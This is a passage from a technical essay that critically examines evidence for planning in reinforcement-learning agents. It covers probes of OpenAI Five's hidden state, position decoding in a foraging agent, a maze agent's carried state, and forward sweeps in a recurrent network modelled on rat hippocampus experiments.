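At 30 seconds the label would be 0.78, and at 90 seconds 0.47. If the event never happens, it is 0.

For rewards, the researchers added instead of taking the maximum:

yₜ = γ yₜ₊₁ + xₜ

Two rewards of 1 that arrive in 30 and 60 seconds give a label of 0.78 + 0.61 = 1.39. Two milestones at the same times would give 0.78, because the milestone label is the maximum of the discounted values, not their sum. The reward label is an ordinary discounted return with a shorter horizon, so a decoder trained on it is in effect a second value function.

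There was a practical difficulty. The decoders learned while the agent was training, and the training system worked on slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. A tower that falls in 60 seconds lies outside a slice that begins now. The researchers therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing label, and discounted backwards from there. If the decoder outputs 0.7 at the end of the slice, the label at the start is

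(1 − 1/900)²⁵⁶ × 0.7 ≈ 0.75 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53

This is too low. The tower falls 194 steps after the slice ends, so the decoder should have output 0.81 there, which would have given the correct 0.61 at the start. As the decoder gets better at predicting closer events, its labels for more distant ones improve too, as in temporal-difference learning.

However, an output of 0.61 is ambiguous. It could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 60 seconds, or that there is a 61% chance that one will fall immediately and otherwise none will fall. Berner and colleagues caution that these outputs are not calibrated probabilities.

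### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They turned each output into a yes or no using a threshold they had chosen on 4,000 other games. They did this for many versions of the agent, from version 0 at the start of training to version 56,000 at the end. The F1 scores ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.85. Predictions of team objectives were best at about version 10,000, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving to the end.

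Version 0 serves as a rough untrained-network control, and even its F1 scores were around 0.6 or higher. Much of the decoders' success therefore does not seem to depend on anything the agent learned. Scores rose above that level with training, but they would also rise if the network had only learned to summarise the visible game more usefully.

The researchers also recorded how early a decoder first correctly predicted each objective. Later versions allowed earlier predictions, and the researchers concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. This lead time depends partly on the threshold. A perfect decoder would detect every tower 30 seconds before it fell with a threshold of 0.78, and 90 seconds before with a threshold of 0.47. Using the earliest correct prediction also tends to lengthen the measured lead time, since an output can cross the threshold, drop back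 and cross it again later.

The most vivid examples come from the two games against OG, the world champions. When enemies chased one hero, the decoder output for its death rose, then fell as the hero ran towards its home base and escaped. The output for a kill rose as two heroes closed in on an opponent. A little after 18 minutes in the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to destroy them.

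In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. Twenty-seven seconds later, the team had reached it, and the decoders now also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend that second tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

Berner and colleagues describe a similar reversal in the first game. As two heroes attacked a tower, the decoder outputs predicting that they would help destroy it rose. Then human players chased the heroes away, and the outputs fell to zero. Half a minute later, the small computer-controlled units that fight for each team destroyed the tower anyway. So the decoders distinguished whether the tower would fall from whether a given hero would help destroy it, rather than simply tracking the tower's health. But the approaching defenders were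 visible, and anyone who could see them might have revised the forecast in the same way.

### Which predictions shaped the memory

If a decoder's errors can change the LSTM, training will push the LSTM to store whatever the decoder needs, so finding that information there later is unsurprising. Berner and colleagues report that one prediction, the probability of winning, did send gradients into the LSTM and the rest of the agent "for historical reasons", though with a very small weight. For the other auxiliary predictions, including the objectives, they used stop_gradient, which lets the decoder learn without changing the LSTM.

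The win probability is therefore poor evidence of anything that emerged without training. The objectives are better evidence, since nobody trained the LSTM to make them decodable, although the reward did encourage it to represent them. Destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points, depending on the tower, and a hero lost one point for dying. The agent also lost points when the enemy earned them. The value head had to anticipate these events, so forecasts of them in the hidden state are not a sign of planning. A single value estimate cannot specify which tower will fall, so the objective decoders must have used other information, but that could have been as simple as the heroes' positions.

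One decoder did influence play. It predicted each hero's final wealth rank within its team, and the item-buying script used this ranking to decide who should buy items that the whole team shared. The developers chose to use the forecast this way, so it is not evidence that the network itself used one.

### Was it planning?

Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent was planning to attack a tower or trying to "opportunistically deal the most damage possible in next few seconds". Being predictable a minute ahead may suggest a plan but doesn't establish one, since a ball rolling into a valley is predictable too. An agent that only reacts to the present can have a very regular future, and a decoder trained on thousands of games can learn where each kind of situation leads.

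The agent learned from distant rewards. When the developers resumed training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes instead of 3, its win rate rose. Cached values are enough to explain this, as they were in the corridor.

Work on human matches suggests that much of the forecasting could come from the visible game alone, though neither paper on OpenAI Five tested this. Katona, Spick and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Die*, trained a feedforward network on features of professional and semi-professional Dota 2 games, such as each hero's health, position and distance from the others. At one setting, it predicted 72.5% of deaths within the next five seconds, and 37.7% of its predictions of death were correct, although only about 1% of the test data came just before a death. Unlike OpenAI Five, the network had the advantage of seeing both teams in full, but it had no access to any player's intentions.

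Objectives are predictable as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Events in MOBA Games*, studied Honor of Kings, a game of the same type. From five seconds of play, their best model predicted with 84% accuracy which team would kill a valuable monster 20 seconds later. This task was easier than the one OpenAI Five's decoders faced, because the model did not have to predict whether anyone would attack at all. In one example, the most important features included how close each team's heroes were to the monster, a dead hero on one side and the difference in gold.

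The forecast in the first game against OG looks less impressive in this light, because a spectator could have guessed what would happen next. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five had killed three human heroes in a row and gathered its own heroes in the middle of the map.

The predictions of enemy objectives are a bigger problem for the claim. The agent had no plan to lose its own buildings, yet the same kind of decoder predicted their destruction, and these predictions kept improving after those of the team's objectives had peaked. They must be forecasts of what the other side would do. The predictions of the team's own attacks could likewise be forecasts of its habitual behavior rather than plans.

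Memory could account for some of the rest. The LSTM may have stored the last seen location of an enemy hero now out of sight, and that location would help a decoder even though it isn't an intention. A fair baseline would therefore be a multilayer perceptron as powerful as the decoders, with the history of observations as input. The decoders' outputs are also close to entries in a successor representation, which requires no simulation.

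Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the missing comparison in Sokoban by training one set of predictors on the current state and action alone, and another that also received the agent's internal activity. For MuZero, which plans explicitly, the predictor got all of the next five actions right in 87% of cases with access to the agent's plans, and 40% without. The hidden state of a recurrent agent of the type that Guez and colleagues built gave a moderate improvement, but so did the activations of a standard actor-critic agent that the paper classes as non-planning. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the state in a form that is easier to learn from. Neither agent's activity helped to predict whether it would step on a randomly chosen square, probably because the square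 had no effect on reward.

The result of such a comparison can also depend on which quantity is being predicted. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a baseline trained on the observable features of simple repeated games predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as a probe of a language model did, but it stayed at chance on two other quantities that the probe could predict. An observation baseline for OpenAI Five might likewise have matched the decoders at predicting deaths but failed to predict objectives a minute away.

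Even if the decoders clearly beat that baseline, we would not know whether the agent used the information. Raiman and colleagues could have tested this by editing a hero's hidden state until the decoder predicted a different tower, then watching where the hero went. Without that test, the results do not meet Taufeeque and colleagues' standard for a causally represented plan. They are even further from meeting Bush and colleagues' definition, because the decoders recovered a forecast of an outcome ("this tower, in about a minute"), not a sequence of actions that the agent might have evaluated. An agent that chose afresh every 0.133 seconds would also have turned away from the tower when a defender arrived, so the forecast's disappearance at that point does not show that the agent changed a plan.

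## Foraging and maze agents: how much of the future the carried state holds

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reported that a foraging agent's hidden state predicted its position 50 to 100 steps later. To interpret this result, we need to know how far ahead a decoder should succeed when the hidden state contains the agent's present position and nothing about its plans. We can work this out because the agent moves at most one square on the grid per step. It is harder to say how well a network without foresight could predict the fall of a tower in Dota 2.

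### A forager with a narrow view

The agent lives in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 × 96 squares, and sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Lakes never run dry, but food comes from cows, which appear at fixed points, wander, and run out as the agent eats them, so the agent has to leave a patch and come back later. Each episode starts with the agent at the centre of a newly generated arena and usually ends when the agent dies.

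At each step, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. It gets no extra reward for exploring or remembering.

Its memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. It has 512 units, and the researchers trained it with PPO for 3 billion steps. They also gave the network an extra output, p̂ₜ, which estimates the agent's present position pₜ relative to its starting point. In the main version, training penalised errors in this estimate as well:

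L = E[ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|² ]

This loss concerns only the agent's current location and does not require a forecast, but it means that reward was not the only thing shaping the hidden state.

### Choosing where to eat

Trained agents began each episode by looping out from the starting point and back, in a new direction each time. Later they moved more directly between patches they had already found. Agents with a feedforward network instead of the GRU got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Memory matters in this task, but an agent could remember where the food was without planning a route to it.

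To find out what drew agents back to a patch, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents. For each meal at a known patch, they went back 50 steps and compared the history of that patch with the histories of the others. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators or already eaten a lot, but these effects were much smaller. The model had a pseudo-R² of 0.12, so it left most of the variation in the agents' choices unexplained.

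The regression treats the patch where the agent ended up eating as its choice. An agent that wandered and ate any cow it saw would also tend to eat at nearby, well-stocked patches, and the patches it had visited most recently would usually be nearby. The published regression did not include distance. *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, a master's thesis by Berg (2025), a co-author of the study, included it for an LSTM version of the agent. Distance and recency both mattered in that analysis, so distance does not fully explain the preference for recent patches. Encounters with predators had no significant effect.

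### Decoding past and future positions

For each time offset k, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's position k steps later, or earlier if k is negative:

p̂ₜ₊ₖ = Aₖ hₜ + bₖ

They measured positions relative to the starting point and fitted the decoders by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They trained the decoders on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter.

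Berg shows why this split matters. When the test moments came at random from the same episode as the training data, the decoder appeared to predict the agent's position 1,000 steps ahead. But hidden states change gradually, so almost every test moment had a near-identical neighbour in the training data. The decoder could in effect infer the time from the hidden state and return the position it had learned for that time. When Berg instead trained the decoder on many episodes and tested it only on their final quarters, this apparent ability disappeared.

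With the stricter split, Simmons-Edler and colleagues could still decode position better than chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and future. Accuracy improved over training, and the same decoder worked across different arenas. In a 2026 article with the same title as the study, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan call the forward predictions "a strong indicator of planning".

Their chance level was the agent's average displacement, which Berg describes as the error to expect from complete ignorance of the agent's position. A lower error shows that the hidden state contains some information about position, but the extra loss had trained the network to represent the agent's present position.

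### What a persistence baseline would predict

A persistence baseline predicts that the agent will be where it is now. Let σ be the agent's typical (root-mean-square) distance from its average position, and ρ the correlation between its position now and its position k steps later. If both stay constant through the episode, three simple guesses have these errors:

| Guess for the position k steps away | Typical error |
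|---|---|
| The average position | σ |
| The present position | σ √(2(1 − ρ)) |
| The present position, shrunk towards the average by a factor of ρ | σ √(1 − ρ²) |

The shrunken guess is the best linear prediction from the present position alone. A decoder fitted separately for each offset can learn the right amount of shrinkage, so it can beat the average-position guess wherever ρ is not zero, even if the hidden state contains only the present position.

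In Berg's tests, errors levelled off at about 10 squares for distant times, so we take σ = 10. Suppose that after 50 steps the agent is typically 8 squares from where it was. That seems plausible for an agent that lingers at patches and, in the published study, slept on 26% of steps. Setting 10 √(2(1 − ρ)) equal to 8 gives ρ = 0.68, and the error of the shrunken guess is

10 √(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 7.3 squares

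A decoder could therefore beat chance by more than a quarter at 50 steps with no information about where the agent was going. If the agent typically moved 10 squares in that time, the error would still be only 8.7.

Persistence also predicts that decoding should work about equally well for the past and the future, because the agent is typically as far from where it was k steps ago as from where it will be in k steps. There is no particular reason for memory and planning to reach equally far. The reported range of 50–100 steps in each direction is roughly what persistence would produce.

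Knowing the agent's heading would improve the forecast further. If the agent has been walking east towards a lake, for example, it will probably be further east five steps later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not report a baseline that used the agent's position, last few moves and current view.

### Predicting movement instead of position

Berg's thesis contains something close to the missing test. Instead of the future position, a decoder had to predict the displacement from the present position:

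dₖ = pₜ₊ₖ − pₜ

Knowing the agent's current position is no longer enough for the decoder to do well. The comparison was the agent's average displacement over k steps, which is close to the error of the persistence baseline. The decoder did no better than this for future movements and slightly better only for the previous 20 steps, which suggests a short memory of where the agent had just been.

Similarly, the published study's decoders for position relative to the agent itself stayed at chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concluded that the agent represents space relative to its starting point rather than its own body. The result is also consistent with a hidden state that encodes where the agent is but little about where it is going.

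Berg's displacement test may not have been very sensitive. The network computes its next action from the hidden state, so the state must contain some information about the next step, but the test did not detect even that. A nonlinear decoder might find more. Berg also ran the test only on the LSTM agent, so the GRU might behave differently. Still, the evidence for foresight disappeared when the decoder had to predict displacement instead of position.

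Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the decoders for past and future positions used overlapping sets of units, and that the overlap shrank at longer offsets. This does not fit the simplest version of persistence, in which every decoder only rescales the present position and so relies on the same units. The separation was clearer in networks from which they had pruned 90% of the weights, but in Berg's comparison the pruned network had more overlap than the dense one. Heading could also produce some separation without a plan. An agent walking east was further west before and will be further east later, so the two decoders should use heading in opposite ways.

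### With and without the position loss

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position loss, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. Reward alone had not led the network to represent position in a form a linear decoder could read. The forecasts therefore depended on a signal the researchers had trained into the network, as we would expect from persistence.

Agents trained without the loss did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns hardly changed. They still explored and foraged, so doing so does not seem to require the decodable forecasts. They may have stored positions in a nonlinear form, or relied more on what they could see. The drop in large arenas suggests that tracking position is useful there. It does not show that the agent used a representation of its future positions, because removing a loss before training can affect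 everything the network learns. The researchers did not edit the trained agent's hidden state to test this.

An earlier experiment produced spatial representations without a loss term for them. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes recurrent agents that learned by reinforcement learning to reach a point given as coordinates. They could sense only their own motion, but they reached the goal about 95% of the time in new environments, followed walls, and took shortcuts. Their memory covered about 1,000 past steps and contained maps of their surroundings, along with neurons that detected collisions.

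The blind agents never received an image, so they had to build these maps by combining information about their movements over time. They have a strong incentive to remember where they have met obstacles, while the forager can see obstacles nearby. That may be why reward was enough to produce maps in the blind agents but did not produce a decodable position in the forager.

But a map built from 1,000 steps of experience is a record of the past. Taking a shortcut is closer to look-ahead, because the agent follows a route it has not walked before. However, to find the shortcut, the agent may need to know only the direction of the goal and that it has not met a wall on that side, without representing the positions it will pass through.

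### Carrying a route from one step to the next

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, tested whether an agent that navigates well also reuses its earlier computation about the route. They adapted the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with two recurrent modules, one updating more slowly than the other. The network repeatedly updates an internal state z before answering. The original model learned from correct solutions, but they trained their version, which has about 541,000 parameters, from scratch by Q-learning, with no correct routes to copy.

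The agent sees the whole maze, including the goal and every door. In one environment, four rooms form a loop with four doorways, one of which is closed at any time. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the closed doorway is chosen again at random. In the other environment, each episode has a new maze with up to ten extra walls and five doors, and each door has a 5% chance of opening or closing at every step. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

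The researchers compared two versions of the agent. One carried the final z from each time step into the next, and the other reset z to a random vector at every step.

| | Carried state | Reset state |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the agent reached the goal | about 99% | about 99% |
| Average path length after training | close to the optimum of about 10 steps | close to the optimum of about 10 steps |
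| Learning speed in random mazes | faster in 4 of 5 runs | slower in 4 of 5 runs |

Short paths through new mazes are good behavioural evidence that the network learned a general way of finding routes, since it could not have memorised every maze. But the reset agent eventually did just as well. It had to work out each move from the current maze without anything from the previous step, so the task does not require a stored plan. The difference in learning speed is weak evidence. If each of the five comparisons were a coin toss, the agent that carried its state would learn faster in at least four of them 19% of the time.

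Dang and Rawlinson also measured how far z was from its final value after each internal update. With a carried state, z started closer to its final value, and in the random mazes it settled faster. It started further away when a door had just changed. They took this to support the idea that z represents a path to the goal and that the agent reuses earlier computation.

A network that only copied its input could produce the same pattern. Suppose z is a single number that moves halfway towards the input x at every update:

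z ← z + 0.5 (x − z)

If x was 10 on the last time step and is 11 now, a carried z starts at 10 and reaches 10.5 after one update, which is 0.5 from its final value. A z reset to 0 reaches only 5.5, which is 5.5 away. If a door also changes and x becomes 13 instead, the carried z is 1.5 away after one update. This toy network has no plan, yet it starts closer to its final value when its state carries over and further away when the environment changes.

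The carried state does save computation in such a network, but it does so by reusing a summary of an almost unchanged maze. In the real agent, that summary could include a route, a set of Q-values or just the layout. Dang and Rawlinson did not train a probe to read a path from z or edit z to see whether the agent would take a different path. Training also sent no gradients from one time step back to the previous one, so it never directly taught the network to store a route for later use.

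They acknowledge that their measurements combined all door changes, whether or not the door was on the agent's route. Measuring the two kinds separately would give a better test. Closing a door on the shortest path changes the input about as much as closing one in a distant corner, but only the first should force the agent to revise a plan. If z changed much more in the first case, a simple copy of the maze could not explain the difference, but a change in the Q-values still could.

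## A recurrent network paused at a junction: forward sweeps along both arms

In a 2020 experiment modelled on one with rats, Justin Jude and Matthias Hennig found that while a recurrent network waited at a junction, the position decoded from its hidden state moved down one of the arms. The agent's present position alone cannot account for this, though it could account for much of the apparent foresight in ForageWorld.

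### Rats at a choice point

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. A researcher who records dozens of these cells at once can estimate the animal's position from which ones are firing.

*On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes experiments that Johnson and David Redish first published in 2007. Rats heard a tone as they ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze. A low tone meant food on the left, and a high tone meant food on the right. The same tone sounded again on the arm if the rat had turned correctly, and a rat that heard nothing often turned back. Another maze had four T-junctions in a row, and the food stayed on the same side for a whole session.

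The researchers recorded 237 cells in three rats. When a rat paused at the junction, cells with place fields further along the arms began to fire, and the decoded position moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. These sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average and took up about 9% of the rat's time at the junction. The rest of the time, the decoded position mostly matched the rat's actual position.

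The sweeps went ahead of the rat far more than behind it, so they were not simply a replay of the path it had just run. They also followed one arm at a time, which general blurring in the position estimate would not produce. Their direction correlated with the rat's movement, but some went left while the rat moved right.

The sweeps also changed with experience. In the maze with four junctions, sweeps down the unrewarded side faded as the rats learned where the food was, and later all sweeps became less common. In the maze with the tones, where every lap needed a new decision, sweeps continued down both arms throughout the session, as we would expect if they helped the rats choose. Many sweeps stopped short of the food, but Johnson points out that a sweep only has to reach a place whose value the rat has already learned.

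It is less clear that the rats used the sweeps. Johnson wrote that the critical test would be to examine the brain areas that receive the hippocampal signal. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) later found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths eight times a second. According to *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* (Neuroscience News), this alternation grew stronger near the decision point but did not seem to control the choice directly. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately in a task where the rewarded location kept changing. The hippocampus therefore matters for such choices, but damaging it also disrupts its other functions, including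 ordinary memory for places, so the result does not show that the rats used the sweeps.

### The same maze for a network

Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, built a simulated version of the maze with the tones. Its walls have random colours that never change. At each step, the agent receives the colour of the wall in each of four directions and one number for the tone, which is zero except at the cue points. The input does not include the agent's position or its movements. An LSTM with 380 units processes this input.

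Training began without rewards. The agent travelled up the stem, turned left after a low tone or right after a high one, and returned to the start along that arm. It made no choices. The network only had to predict the wall colours at the next step, using a linear readout of its hidden state:

ĉₜ₊₁ = W hₜ + b

The loss was the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual colours. The colours beyond the junction depended on which way the agent turned, and the only clue to the turn was a tone heard five steps earlier. The network therefore had to learn to store the tone.

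The researchers then added two reward sites on each return arm, active only on the side the tone had indicated. The agent could now choose its direction at the top of the stem, and again at one point on each arm, where a second tone sounded only if it had turned correctly. Another linear readout of the same hidden state produced Q-values, and training reduced a combined loss:

L = |Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q′(s′, a\*))| + 0.5 L_colour

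Here L_colour is the loss from the colour predictions. The rest is the temporal-difference error for Q-values, computed with double Q-learning. The current network picks the best next action, a\*, and an older copy of the network, Q′, estimates that action's value. This limits the overestimates that ordinary deep Q-learning tends to produce. The copy was refreshed every 15 training iterations.

The discount factor γ was 0.8, because higher values often led to agents that turned back on the arms unnecessarily. The first reward site is seven steps beyond the junction, so a reward of 1 there contributes 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 to the value of the correct turn and only 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09 to the value at the cue point. As with the value heads of the earlier agents, the Q-readout's prediction of future reward is not evidence of look-ahead.

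After about a thousand training iterations, the agent made the right turn every time and had stopped turning back.

### Decoding a location

To find out what position the hidden state represented, Jude and Hennig trained a separate decoder after the reward training had ended. It was a linear probe with one logit ℓₖ for each location k in the maze, and the softmax function turned the logits into probabilities:

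pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The decoder's errors did not change the LSTM, so the decoder could not have created the representation it decoded. Its target was the agent's next location, so the decoded position should be one step ahead even when the agent is moving. That offset is far too small to explain a decoded position halfway round the maze.

A more serious problem is that the probabilities must add up to 1, so the decoder always indicates some position, even when the activity resembles nothing it was trained on. The same problem arises with rats, because researchers normally check a decoder against the animal's true position, and this doesn't work when the decoded position is supposed to be somewhere else. Johnson instead checked for consistency, meaning whether the cells as a group fire in the pattern expected for the decoded place.

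Jude and Hennig's closest equivalent was a projection of the network's activity into a few dimensions. When the agent paused after a low tone, the activity first ran alongside the path for real trips to the left. It then switched abruptly to the path for trips to the right, and finished where the left-hand path ends. The paused network therefore seems to pass through states like those of real trips, although states that look close in a projection may be further apart in the full network.

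### The paused trial

In the main experiment, the agent started at the bottom of the stem, heard the low tone at step 4 and reached the junction at step 9. The researchers held it there and gave the network the same observation at every later step. They ran this test after the colour training alone and again after the reward training.

| Time step | After colour training alone | After reward training |
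|---|---|---|
| 4 | low tone, indicating left | low tone, indicating left |
| 9 | agent stops at the junction | agent stops at the junction |
| 10 to 14 | decoded position moves down the left arm | decoded position moves down the left arm |
| 14 to 16 | jumps further down the left arm | jumps to the right arm |
| later | reaches the start of the maze at step 26 | moves along the right arm towards the start, jumps back to the left arm at step 32, continues to the start and stays there |

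With a high tone, the sides were reversed. The results were similar when Jude and Hennig set the visual input to zero during the pause, so the changing position came from the network's internal dynamics, not from the colours in its input.

Reward training also moved the place fields of 50 of the 380 units forward along the maze to reward sites, as researchers have seen in rats. Jude and Hennig suggest this may happen because predictions of reward spread backwards from the reward sites during learning. But the fields drifted over many training iterations, so the drift does not show that the network was looking ahead during any one trial.

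Another 163 units had place fields at the start of the maze, and about 60% of these responded differently depending on which arm was rewarded. This difference probably reflects the arm the agent had just returned from. Jude and Hennig compare these units to rat cells that encode a destination, but the rewarded side was random and the tone came later, so no unit could have encoded the next destination at the start of a trip.

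### No sweep without the predictive loss

Jude and Hennig also trained networks with parts of the procedure left out.

| Training | Decoded position during the pause | Trips needed to learn the reward task |
|---|---|---|
| Colour prediction only | moves down the indicated arm | no reward task |
| Colour prediction, then combined loss | moves down both arms | fewest |
| Combined loss from the start | moves down both arms | about three times as many |
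| Q-learning alone from the start | does not move ahead | more than twice as many |
| Colour prediction, then Q-learning alone | does not move ahead | far more, and less often the best route |

The sweep therefore depended on the predictive loss. Networks trained only to predict reward could learn the task perfectly without a sweep. Earlier training on colours did not help unless the colour loss was kept during Q-learning, because Q-learning on its own quickly overwrote the map of the maze.

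Jude and Hennig describe the reinforcement learning in their agent as model-free, which is true of the Q-learning. But they also explicitly trained the same network to predict its next observation, so the sweep did not emerge from learning about reward alone. This training did not give the network a full transition model. The colour readout takes no action as input, so it predicts what usually comes next rather than what each possible move would lead to. In this respect it is more like a successor representation, which depends on how the agent normally behaves.

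### Why prediction keeps the map

Q-learning only requires the network to distinguish situations that have different values. The network might be three steps from a reward on the left arm after a low tone, or three steps from a reward on the right arm after a high tone. If the rest of the two trips is the same, the values are too, and the network can use one internal state for both. But the wall colours differ, so a network that has to predict them must represent the two places differently.

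If networks trained by Q-learning alone merged locations in this way, a decoder would struggle to follow a sweep even if one occurred. Comparing how well the decoder tracked each kind of agent during normal movement would show whether this is a problem. The absence of a decodable sweep is still strong evidence against the map-like activity that the other networks showed.

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) studied the effect of such losses more directly in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*. Their agent searched for a hidden reward on an 8 × 8 grid. One part of its network, the encoder, compressed an image of the grid into a short list of numbers, z. A second part computed Q-values from z, and a third predicted how z would change after each action. The loss had one term for the accuracy of these predictions and another that pushed the z values of randomly chosen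 states apart. Without the second term, the network could predict perfectly by giving every state the same z.

With Q-learning alone, z spread out the states near the reward and left more units silent. Adding only the term that pushes states apart spaced them evenly, but the spacing did not reflect which squares were neighbours. With the full predictive loss, the arrangement of states resembled the grid, and the agent learned faster. Units in the predicting part developed place fields, which were much rarer without the predictive loss.

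When Fang and Stachenfeld moved the reward and retrained only the Q-values, networks that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster. When they instead shuffled the connections between squares, the predictive loss was a disadvantage, because z still reflected the old transitions.

These agents chose actions from Q-values without first simulating a path. Prediction helped by shaping z during training. Fang and Stachenfeld argue that the hippocampus could likewise help learning "without being used to generate sequences or support planning". A map in the hidden state is therefore not enough to show that an agent looks ahead.

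Prediction does not always produce such a map. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) shows this with a very simple task. There are S places in a row. The network receives a place s and a move a of at most A steps in either direction, and has to output the place s + a. With 20 places, there are 58 possible combinations for moves of up to one step and 310 for moves of up to ten. The network could memorise every combination, but as the number grows, it becomes relatively simpler to represent the places as points on a line and add the move.

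Ratzon and Barak measured how many dimensions the network's representation used with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

where each σᵢ measures the strength of one dimension. Four equally strong dimensions give a PR of 4, and a single one gives 1. In deep networks, the PR dropped once A was large enough, and the places lined up in order. The necessary A grew in proportion to the number of places. When the network only had to predict short moves, it could be perfectly accurate without representing the row.

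*Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* also found that a network can have place fields without being able to generate a path. Every form of prediction it tested produced units with place fields, but only recurrent networks that predicted several steps ahead and received the agent's head direction could also produce trajectories without input. Jude and Hennig's network did something similar with next-step prediction and no direction signal. Their maze may have made this easier because it is a one-way loop. Once the turn is known, each place has only one successor, so the network just has to learn the order.

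### Look-ahead or a sequence that runs on

The simplest explanation for why the decoded position moved down the indicated arm during the pause is that the network had learned a sequence and continued it. In training, the agent moved to a new place at every time step, and the network had no movement signal to distinguish walking from standing still. It could therefore have learned to advance its internal position at every step. If so, the decoded position during the pause is a mistaken estimate of the agent's current position rather than a forecast.

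The speed of the decoded movement supports this explanation. A real trip from the junction to the last reward site takes 13 steps, and the agent then has to continue to the start. After colour training alone, the decoded position travelled from the junction to the start in 17 steps, roughly the pace of a real trip. The rats' sweeps covered much of an arm in a fraction of a second, far faster than the animals could run.

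Counting steps probably doesn't fully explain the sweeps. When Jude and Hennig removed all sensory input except the tone and trained the network on reward alone, it could not learn the task. But a network that uses colours to track its position during normal movement can still continue a familiar sequence when the colours stop changing.

Later work shows that such sequences need not involve a decision. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) and *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (2026) both build on a proof by Krishna and colleagues (2024) about networks with random noise in their activity. The networks learn path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up movements. Under certain assumptions, including that the network does this as well as possible, its activity r changes roughly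 as follows when the input stops:

r ← r + ε ∇ log p(r) + noise

Here p(r) is how common the activity pattern r is during the task, and ε is a small step size. The gradient term pulls the activity towards common patterns, and the noise keeps it moving among them. The network therefore replays sequences like those of real movement, even without a reward or a choice. The proof shows that spontaneous, realistic sequences can be a by-product of learning to track position, though it does not directly cover Jude and Hennig's LSTM, which had to track its position from colours without a movement signal.

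The jump to the other arm is harder to explain as the continuation of a single sequence. It appeared only after reward training, which also changed what the agent experienced. During the colour training, a low tone always led to the left arm. Once the agent could choose, it began by turning at random, so the network also had to predict colours on the right arm after a low tone. The jump could result from this change in experience rather than from the network evaluating the other arm. A useful control would be to train a network on colours alone while the agent turns at random. If its decoded position also visited both arms, reward would not be necessary for the switch.

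The second tone suggests a more specific explanation, which Jude and Hennig did not test. In reward training, silence at the second cue point meant that the agent had taken the wrong arm. No tone sounds during the pause, so when the decoded position reaches the cue point on the left arm, the silence is evidence that the agent is on the right arm. A network that had learned this would correct its estimate by switching to that arm.

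The timing is about right, since the switch comes five or six steps after the agent stops and the first reward site is seven steps from the junction. This would also explain why the network trained only on colours, which had never been given the second tone, stayed on the left, but not the jump back at step 32. A researcher could test the idea by playing the second tone to the paused network at about step 14 and checking whether the decoded position stays on the left arm.

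### Does the sweep affect the choice?

The agent does not need the sweep for its ordinary decisions. It only has to remember the tone and turn to the side the tone indicated. On a normal trip it turns correctly every time, as soon as it reaches the junction, so a sweep that takes more than twenty steps to cover both arms would come too late.

The sweep could still influence the agent's decision after a pause. To compare the two arms, the network would have to evaluate each one, keep the first result while evaluating the second, and use the difference to choose. Part of this is easy to check because the Q-readout produces values at every step of the pause. If these values rose as the decoded position approached an active reward site and stayed low on the other arm, the network would at least be assigning values to places it was not in. Jude and Hennig did not report these values.

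A researcher could also release the agent after pauses of different lengths. A long pause might make its choices worse, because the network's decoded position ended at the start of the maze and stayed there, whereas the rats' was back at the junction most of the time. The Q-values come from the same hidden state as the decoded position, so they might no longer be right for a choice at the junction. Intervening on the sweep would be more informative. If preventing the sweep from visiting one arm changed the agent's turn, and an equally large random change to the hidden state did not, the sweep would be affecting the decision.

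Without such a result, the experiment does not meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. The decoded path resembles a sequence of future moves, but there is no evidence that the network evaluates it or acts on it. The agent never paused during training, so training could not have shaped its activity during a pause to be useful for the next move.

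## Agents built with a pause for internal simulation

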